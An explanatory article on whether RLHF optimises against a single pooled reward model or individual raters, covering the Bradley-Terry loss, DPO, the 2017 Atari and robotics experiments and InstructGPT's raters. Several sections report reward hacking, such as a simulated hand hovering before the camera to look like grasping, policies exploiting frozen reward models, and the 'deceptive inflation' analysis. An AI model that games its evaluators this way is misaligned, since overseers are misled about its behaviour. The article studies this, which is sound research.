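# Whether RLHF optimises against one reward model or against individual raters

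## What the policy is trained against

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of their output. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of text. A model with only that training often ignores instructions, makes up facts or writes something offensive, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from helping a user. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, and further training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely.

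Raters, whom many papers call labelers, annotators or contractors, are the people who compare the model's responses. They differ in knowledge, patience and taste, but share some blind spots. The usual method combines their judgements into one learned scoring function, the reward model, and then trains the language model, the policy, to score well on it. If the policy's answers are flattering or falsely confident, the cause may be the reward model, the raters' judgements, or how those judgements were combined. A larger reward model might fix the first problem, but it would not correct the raters' mistakes.

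### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT and that later accounts still treat as standard. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The later training stages start from this supervised model.

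A rater then saw one prompt with four to nine responses from the model and ranked them. Each ranking was split into comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt that rater preferred. Four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The team trained the reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$.

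Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a latent reward and sets the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers choose its weights $\phi$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

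$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons from all raters. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

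Suppose 40 raters compare the same two responses, and 30 choose A while 10 choose B. This loss is smallest when the predicted chance of A is 75%, which means scoring A higher than B by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Suppose instead that all 40 raters are alike and unsure, each with a 75% chance of picking A. On average, the fitted difference is the same 1.1, so nobody could tell from the reward model which population had produced the data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, that the standard formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the fitted reward.

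In the last stage the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which keeps each update small) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The full objective for a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

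where $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for the supply of prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised model it started as: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each response than the reference model does. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had this structure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same objective, with the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

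The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to use:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces the two earlier responses equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A three times as often as B, which happens to match the raters' 30 to 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to one, so a moderate majority among raters becomes a near-certainty in the policy. Real training only approximates this solution, but it still sharpens preferences in the same direction, which is often what developers want. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good model should be aware of without asserting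 it in half of its answers. But the sharpening almost eliminates B whether the ten raters who chose it were mistaken or merely had a different and reasonable taste.

In this pipeline, the policy trains against one reward model. Its training signal about quality is $r(x,y)$, which does not take the rater as an input. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

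Developers can collect new comparisons of the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again, so raters may still influence training between rounds, though only through the reward model. A prompt may also reveal its writer's opinions, and if the same person judges the responses, agreeing with those opinions may earn a higher score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the field, lists whether one person should do both jobs as an unsettled question.

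Researchers have built variants that take account of the rater. In some, each rater has a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference in reward, so that careless raters count for less, but there is still only one underlying ranking of responses. Others, which Liu and colleagues describe as personalised reward models, use information about the rater to compute the score. Developers who use such a model must still decide whose information to supply when they train the policy, and supplying an average brings back much of the averaging across raters that the change was meant to avoid.

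### Why a model stands in for the raters

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy tries, and having people score so many would be too expensive. A reward model can score new responses without anyone reading them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the approach to simulated robots and Atari games, called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and aimed to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

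Human comparisons are still expensive. Lambert puts the cost of collecting them well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. A typical contract might run for six weeks, with comparisons arriving in weekly batches and much of the early data going to waste. Raters on that schedule cannot supply the scores a training run needs every second. Many newer teams avoid human data altogether and use another AI model's judgements or a ready-made reward model.

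Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might look like a way round the problem, because it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

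$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

That is the loss for one comparison, and training minimises its average over all of them. Each entry in the data is still a prompt, a winner and a loser, with no record of who chose. The quantity $h_\theta$ serves as the reward and is the same for every rater. If thirty raters prefer A and ten prefer B, training still pulls $h_\theta$ towards a value 1.1 higher for A than for B. Liu and colleagues also note that DPO inherits the single scalar utility and the Bradley-Terry link.

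Basic DPO removes one source of error because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and so never rewards the policy for new responses that a separate reward model overrates. The policy's implicit reward can still be wrong about responses unlike those in the set, and DPO pools comparisons from different raters just as reward-model training does.

### Three sources of error

A small model helps to keep the possible faults apart. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let rater $i$ give a response the score

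$$s_i = q + c + b_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ an error that all raters share, $b_i$ the personal bias of rater $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ noise, such as a moment's inattention. Let 40 raters count equally, and let their personal biases be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The average of 40 such biases has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.16. With 400 raters it would be 0.05. Noise shrinks in the same way. But if every rater overrates confident-sounding answers by 0.5, the average overrates them by 0.5 too, and hiring more raters does not help. The shared error is already as large as the typical leftover personal bias with a pool of only four.

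The reward model then adds an error $e$ of its own, because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons to responses that no rater has seen. What the policy trains on is roughly

$$r = q + c + \bar{b} + \bar{\varepsilon} + e,$$

with bars for averages over the pool.

How much of this counts as error depends on what $b_i$ stands for. If rater 7 has a quirk about semicolons, averaging it away is an improvement. If half the raters want brief answers and half want thorough ones, $\bar b$ is near zero, but neither half gets what it asked for and the average loses a real difference in preference. What counts as personal or shared also depends on the population the developer has in mind. Forty raters from one hiring agency may share a view that most users reject, which is agreement within the pool but belongs in $c$ when the raters are compared with the users.

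Fitting a Bradley-Terry model differs from plain averaging because it uses raters' choices, which don't record how strongly each rater preferred one option. Suppose 30 raters put A ahead of B by 2 points on their own scales and 10 put B ahead by 8. The average score favours B by half a point. But if each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins about 66% of the comparisons and the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.67. In this respect the fit is closer to an election than to an average, and under some conditions its ranking matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate.

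### Telling the errors apart

The scores alone aren't enough to tell which error is present, because $q$ appears nowhere in the data. It can help to show responses from the trained policy to new raters from the same pool, under the same instructions, and also to judges who are better informed than the original raters because they are experts, have more time or have the correct answer.

If the reward model scores a response highly but the fresh raters reject it, the error is in the reward model, which has mispredicted what people like its own raters would say. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports this pattern under heavy optimisation, where people's actual preferences fell below the predicted ones and eventually became negatively correlated with the reward model's scores. If the fresh raters approve but the better-informed judges reject the response, the reward model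 may have predicted its raters accurately, and the fault is in the human signal. If the fresh raters split, and each side makes the same choice when asked again, the problem is how to aggregate their preferences, and a more accurate reward model would still only summarise a divided group.

The check has weak points. It needs several raters per response, because one rating cannot show disagreement, and it needs the second showing to separate real disagreement from noise. The instructions also have to stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. That choice was defensible, but a response that failed under the evaluation instructions might have passed under the labelling instructions, so its failure would not by itself show that the reward model was wrong. Better-informed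 judges are the hardest requirement to meet, because on many questions nobody is clearly better informed, and on questions of taste the phrase means little. The errors can also occur together.

### The dispute over which gap matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, focuses on the human ratings. He argues that raters' mistakes are regular and predictable, and can be described compactly. A system that learns faithfully from the ratings therefore learns the mistakes too, and if it then maximises what it has learned, it will favour the cases in which people err. He expects a system that did both perfectly to be lethal.

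Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between Doomimir, who is sure that disaster is coming, and Simplicia, who is not. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly lower performance. She cites experiments with handwritten digits, in which a network can train on twenty noisy labels for every correct one and still perform well, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

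The digit experiments concern $\varepsilon$ and perhaps $b$ in the small model. Given the proviso, they provide little evidence about $c$, because once most raters make the same mistake, the most common label is wrong. So the result is good evidence that RLHF can work despite careless raters, but it neither supports nor weakens Yudkowsky's claim about systematic error.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended the claim in Doomimir's voice, cautioning that he would not necessarily say all of it in his own. He argued that a system need not be superhuman to learn raters' predictable mistakes, citing the simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. He also thought that training on internet text makes these mistakes easier to learn, since the text contains so much about what people fall for. He repeated hearsay that people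 who work with RLHF find larger models exploiting rater mistakes more, and Davis asked for details.

Davis replied that practical RLHF has two proxy gaps. One is between what raters approve and what is good. The other is between what the reward model predicts and what raters would approve, and it exists because developers cannot afford to use people's ratings directly. He conceded that two gaps are worse than one, but said the second can be measured. He cited the summarisation results, in which a little optimisation raised the summaries' human ratings and more lowered them. The worst summaries were visibly odd, with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". He thought the KL penalty was useful because it keeps the policy away from such regions. Wentworth answered that the experiment still judged summaries by human ratings, so it could not detect rating errors that nobody notices,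 such as when a reader who never checks citations approves invented ones.

Davis and Wentworth are each right about the gap they describe, and the summarisation result bears only on Davis's second gap. The exact solution given earlier allows a rough comparison of the penalty's effect in each case. Suppose raters overrate one response by 0.5, all other responses score equally, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The extra reward multiplies the odds of that response by $e^5$, about 148. If the response is a popular misconception to which the reference model already gives a 10% chance, the best policy gives it about 94% of the time. If it is an attempt to bribe the rater, with a starting chance of one in a million, its chance rises only to about one in 6,700. The penalty restrains strange outputs far better than ordinary human mistakes, because those mistakes are already common in the text the model learned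 from. This supports both Davis's view that bribes and threats are unlikely under present methods and Wentworth's worry about errors that look normal.

People answering a question on the forum LessWrong, *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, disagreed in a similar way. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want. One contributor put much of the blame on the reward model, arguing that reward models approximate human feedback so poorly that even simple optimisation exploits their errors and leaves the policy far from where real human feedback would have taken it. InstructGPT is some evidence against the strong form of this view. Raters preferred its responses to those of the supervised model it started from, so its reward model was at least good enough to improve the policy at that degree of optimisation.

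One contributor remarked that RLHF in practice means hiring "some mechanical turkers" to think for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with citations from the web, replied that most of the difficulty lies in getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale. WebGPT's raters had a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic then withdrew the word "seconds" but kept the rest of the objection. The researcher estimated that collecting the data properly took about a third of the effort that went into WebGPT, or two thirds counting the citations that helped raters check answers. These figures describe one team's effort and don't measure how much error remained in the raters' judgements, or how it compared with the reward model's own error.

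## The 2017 robot and Atari experiments

A video game has a built-in score, so it is easier to tell a reward model's errors from its raters' errors than it is with a question-answering system. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without giving them the score, and blacked out the on-screen score in the games. The agents learned from people's choices between short video clips, and the researchers later used the hidden score to check the results. The method already included much of the later RLHF design, such as pooling several people's choices into one reward.

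### Three processes at once

InstructGPT's developers fitted a reward model, then trained the policy against it. In the 2017 system, these steps overlapped. One process ran the agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train its policy to increase the total predicted reward. Another sent pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour to a person, who could pick the better clip, declare a tie or click "can't tell". A third refitted the reward model, which the team called a reward predictor, to the comparisons collected so far. The first process then used the refitted predictor, so the way the agent's behaviour was rewarded kept changing while it learned.

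The predictor gives a reward to each moment of play, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaces a response's reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each entry in the database holds two clips and a judgement. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the rater could not compare. No entry identifies the rater, although several contractors might work on the same run in different time slots.

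The predictor saved the team most of the cost of direct human feedback. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 timesteps a second. The human-labelled runs each used 5,500 comparisons of two 25-timestep clips, so the raters saw at most 275,000 timesteps, about 0.55% of the total, which is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 1%. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gives a lower figure of around 0.1%. A typical comparison took contractors three to five seconds. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. At the same wage, paying someone to watch a whole run once would cost about $6,700.

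### The averaged predictor and the careless rater

The 2017 reward was an average over several networks, normally three, although later descriptions of RLHF usually mention one reward model. The team trained each network on its own random resample of the database and put the outputs on a common scale before averaging them. To choose which pairs to send people, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and selected the ones on which the networks' predictions varied most.

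Every network in this ensemble learned from the same mixture of all the raters' choices, so the networks don't represent individual raters. If two contractors always disagreed about one kind of clip, all three networks would, given enough comparisons, predict even odds, and the spread between their predictions would not reveal the disagreement. The spread mostly measures how limited the data are. Averaging the networks can reduce error from the chance selection of comparisons each one saw, but it can't recover which rater preferred what. Using the spread to choose questions did not clearly help, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The direct follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dropped the ensemble because it slowed training and selected clips no better than chance.

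The other feature that later accounts tend to omit is an explicit allowance for human error. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a rater almost never picks a clip that is much worse. Real raters press the wrong key at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which Ibarz and colleagues write as

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05,$$

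where $\hat P$ is the Bradley-Terry prediction and $\hat P_e$ is what the loss uses. The predicted chance now stays between 5% and 95%. If the predictor puts one clip 10 points ahead and the rater chooses the other, the plain loss for that comparison is 10, while the adjusted loss is 3. A single slip can no longer drag the predictor far from the rest of the data.

The adjustment suits random slips, which are as likely to favour one clip as the other, but it makes a shared mistake slightly worse. Suppose a misleading camera angle leads raters to choose the inferior clip 80% of the time. Without the adjustment, the fitted model scores that clip higher by $\log 4$, or 1.39. With it, $\hat P$ must be 83% for $\hat P_e$ to match the data, and the gap grows to $\log 5$, or 1.61, because the formula treats some of the correct answers as slips.

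The assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time was a reasonable estimate of noise, if a little low. Such raters are wrong in 5% of cases, and Ibarz and colleagues found mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their own human-labelled runs. When they added errors at similar rates to perfect labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

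### Human labels against perfect ones

To see how much relying on human judgement reduced performance, the 2017 team also ran the system with a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, they compared 700 human comparisons with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. With 700 labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better. The team thought this might be because the predictor gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier.

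Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, so in the worst of these tasks 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 perfect ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. The instructions had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the official reward. The human results come from a single run per task and the synthetic ones from averages of five, so small differences between them mean little. A member of the team did the labelling for two of the tasks.

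On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The team suggested this might be due to labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. Only the inconsistency between contractors comes from pooling different people's labels, and the team didn't measure how much each factor contributed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because such short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better with human labels than with synthetic ones or with reinforcement learning on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score, whereas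 raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

On Ant and Enduro, raters departed from the official reward in a consistent direction, and the agent did better as a result. Ibarz and colleagues found cases where such departures led to worse play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The reward model had learned the rater's priorities reasonably well, but those priorities did not suit the game.

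### Pong without new comparisons

The clearest example of the opposite fault also comes from Pong, in a test where the 2017 team collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

The labels in this test were synthetic, so the problem came from the predictor, not from rater mistakes or disagreement. The predictor had been trained on clips of the agent's early play and captured only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the comparisons had not covered. Leike and colleagues explain that the predicted reward in such situations can be too high, which reinforces the agent for seeking them out.

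The diagnostic from the previous section is easy to apply here because the game score is both the original rater and the better-informed judge. The synthetic rater would rank a clip of a point won above a clip of the endless volley, so the predictor was wrong about the rater's preferences. New comparisons can correct this error because they include clips of the agent's current behaviour, where the predictor is wrong, and the rater labels those clips correctly. When comparisons continued throughout training, the agent trained on synthetic labels played Pong about as well as one trained on the true score.

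Freezing a reward model can fail even after it has finished training. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than continued labelling in any game. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. A reward model could therefore be good enough for the agent it was trained alongside and still contain loopholes that a new agent would find.

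In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", policies persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. With continued labelling, the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, until new labels corrected the reward model. This is good evidence for collecting human labels throughout training, though it comes from games whose important events mostly fit into a clip of under two seconds. Standard language-model training is closer to the frozen condition because it refits the reward model only between rounds.

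### The hand in front of the ball

In the project's most famous failure, which Wentworth cited, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This example appears in OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), but not in the paper.

Fresh raters watching the same video would presumably approve as well, and the reward model would have predicted their approval correctly. Someone who could see the scene from the side, or read the positions of the hand and ball from the simulator, would reject the behaviour. The fault therefore lies in the human feedback. Adding more raters would not average it away, since they would all see the same camera view.

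Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite the robot hand as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw, and model the problem generally. In their model, the rater sees only an observation of what happened, forms a belief about the events behind it, and judges by the average value of those events under that belief. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, standard RLHF, even with infinitely many comparisons, leads to a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

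Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0, and let $p$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hand seen over the ball actually holding it. One robot tries to grasp the ball, succeeding 60% of the time and visibly dropping it otherwise. Another only hovers its hand over the ball and appears to be holding it 95% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward averages $0.6p$ for the grasping robot and $0.95p$ for the hovering one, while their true values are 0.6 and 0. Hovering therefore earns the higher reward for any $p$ above zero. A more suspicious rater lowers both averages in the same proportion, so a general warning to be careful would not change which policy earns more reward.

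Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the learned policy by more than the truly best policy, and the learned policy earns a higher learned score. The definition doesn't require the robot to intend anything. Their simplified model has a single rater whose beliefs do not depend on which policy produced the video. They note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

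OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. New comparisons could teach the predictor to prefer a real grasp only once raters could tell grasping from hovering. A statistical correction for the raters' limited view would probably not have been enough. Lang and colleagues show that when two outcomes produce the same observation, a rater's choices may reveal only the outcomes' average value, weighted by how likely the rater believes each one to be. This holds even if the learner knows exactly what the rater believes. They suggest combining cheap judgements from a partial view with some expensive ones from a full view.

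The main robotics experiments were unlikely to reveal errors of this kind. The standard tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, but the team removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Without it, a robot that won its raters' approval by using large torques would not have scored lower on the benchmark.

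## InstructGPT and its forty or so raters

In the 2017 experiments, researchers could check the raters' judgements against a game score or a simulator. InstructGPT had no such check. Its users asked for stories, advice, summaries and rewrites, and the main measure of a good answer was whether people preferred it, so the choice of raters mattered more than it had in Pong.

### Choosing the raters

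Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also replied to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used this question to cover a broad range of areas. They chose contractors by judgement, with rough cut-offs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6.

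Most of the test favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. After hiring the raters, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They kept the group small to work closely with people doing the task full-time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

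In the small model from the first section, this kind of selection narrows the spread of the personal biases $b_i$. It does not reduce the shared error $c$ where the researchers have the same blind spot, and may increase it. The screening probably did not narrow the pool much, though, because a 75% cut-off is close to the 73% rate at which OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another in the earlier summarisation project.

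Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Among them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The prompts came from a different group, OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The raters had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted, and could not see where the response would appear.

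### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, about four fifths of them from customers and the rest written by raters. With four to nine responses per prompt, the rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, including ties. That is a large number from about 40 people, and comparisons from the same ranking are not independent evidence. If a rater who dislikes bullet points puts four bulleted responses below five plain ones, that one dislike produces 20 comparisons.

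The researchers also found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons together, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They then processed all the comparisons from one ranking together and divided the loss by the number of comparisons. This stopped the overfitting and kept a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, though each ranking still reflected only one person's opinion.

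Besides ranking responses, raters gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The reward model's loss did not use these scores or answers. The interface also encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but the team dropped ties before training, whereas the 2017 system had counted each tie as half a vote for each response. Dropping ties can make a pair that most raters thought equal look like a clear win for one response. If six of ten raters call two responses equal, three prefer A and one prefers B, counting ties as half votes gives A 60% and a fitted gap of 0.41, while dropping them gives A 75% and a gap of 1.10.

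The reward model did not receive the rater's identity either, although the team knew it and later used it to sort comparisons by rater. It also did not receive the version of the instructions that the rater had followed, though the instructions changed during the project. Because of cost, usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, so the model had no information about whether a second rater would have agreed.

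InstructGPT's raters therefore judged different prompts rather than voting on each pair of responses, and training fitted a single set of weights to all their judgements. If two raters with opposite tastes judged similar prompts, the data contained conflicting preferences, with nothing to mark them as a disagreement between raters. The resulting 6-billion-parameter reward model then scored responses from policies of every size up to 175 billion parameters.

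### How often raters agreed

Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The table compares this with OpenAI's two earlier projects. Raters who guessed would agree 25% of the time when choosing the best of four responses and about 50% of the time when choosing the better of two. To make these rates comparable, the last column rescales them so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

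| Source | Who agreed with whom | Choice | Agreement | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | Best of four | about 60% | 47 |
| | Researchers with raters, on positive style | Best of four | 38% | 17 |
| | Researchers with raters, on summaries | Best of four | 46% | 28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% | 46 |
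| | Researchers with raters | Better of two | 77% | 54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | Better of two | 72.6% | 45 |
| | Held-out raters with each other | Better of two | 77.3% | 55 |

Adjusted for guessing, the researchers' agreement with each other was about the same in 2019 and 2020. Even people who had designed the task and discussed it together often disagreed, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. Agreement depends on the responses as well as on the people judging them, which may be why the held-out raters, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did.

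The low agreement between researchers and raters in 2019 visibly affected the trained model's summaries. Raters preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers had instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying, and they suspected that some raters checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

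This shortcut made some sense, because the copying model was far more accurate than the versions that paraphrased more. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. But they had wanted a different kind of summary. The reward model seems to have predicted its raters well, and the main fault was the shortcut the raters shared. New raters with the same habit would have confirmed the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* therefore warns that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, and training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

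OpenAI responded in its next project by training every rater to agree with the researchers and monitoring agreement throughout. It also switched to large batches of comparisons, which made quality easier to control. As a result, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (see table). This is slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error overlap.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with that of Bai and colleagues, who described Anthropic's use of RLHF in 2022. Bai's team removed a few workers whose work was very poor, but did not select workers for agreement. It mostly let people decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that many varied labels would be as useful as fewer, more carefully checked ones. In a project like that, low agreement with the researchers doesn't necessarily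 mean the data is bad.

### Predicting a fifth group from the other four

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned its own raters' habits. They divided the comparisons by rater into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn and with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out raters 69.6% of the time. An appendix seems to swap these figures, but Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly in the main text that accuracy fell for the held-out group.

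A loss of 2.8 percentage points is small. If the reward model had relied heavily on particular raters' tastes, it should have done much worse on raters it wasn't trained on. The test is therefore good evidence that the reward model had learned something most raters in this pool had in common. It is weaker evidence about any one rater, because a group of around eight can have an ordinary overall result even if one member is very unusual.

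The accuracy is harder to interpret. A reward model without the rater's identity as an input can do no better than predict the majority's choice on every pair, and how often that is right depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did, and the best possible reward model would be right 84% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model could be right more often than that. So if the test comparisons resembled those used to measure agreement, the reward model's accuracy could have been close to the maximum possible or more than 11 points below it.

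A rating error shared by every group would not lower the held-out score. If every group overrates confident answers, a reward model trained on four of them learns to do the same and correctly predicts the fifth group's ratings. InstructGPT's hedging is a likely example of a shared error, though in the opposite direction. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, the raters followed the instructions, the reward model correctly learned their preference, and a fifth group given the same instructions would have shared it.

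Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress might shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so pooling those choices would not remove the shift. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. Most public evidence on strain among such workers comes from content moderation, with much less on people who rank responses.

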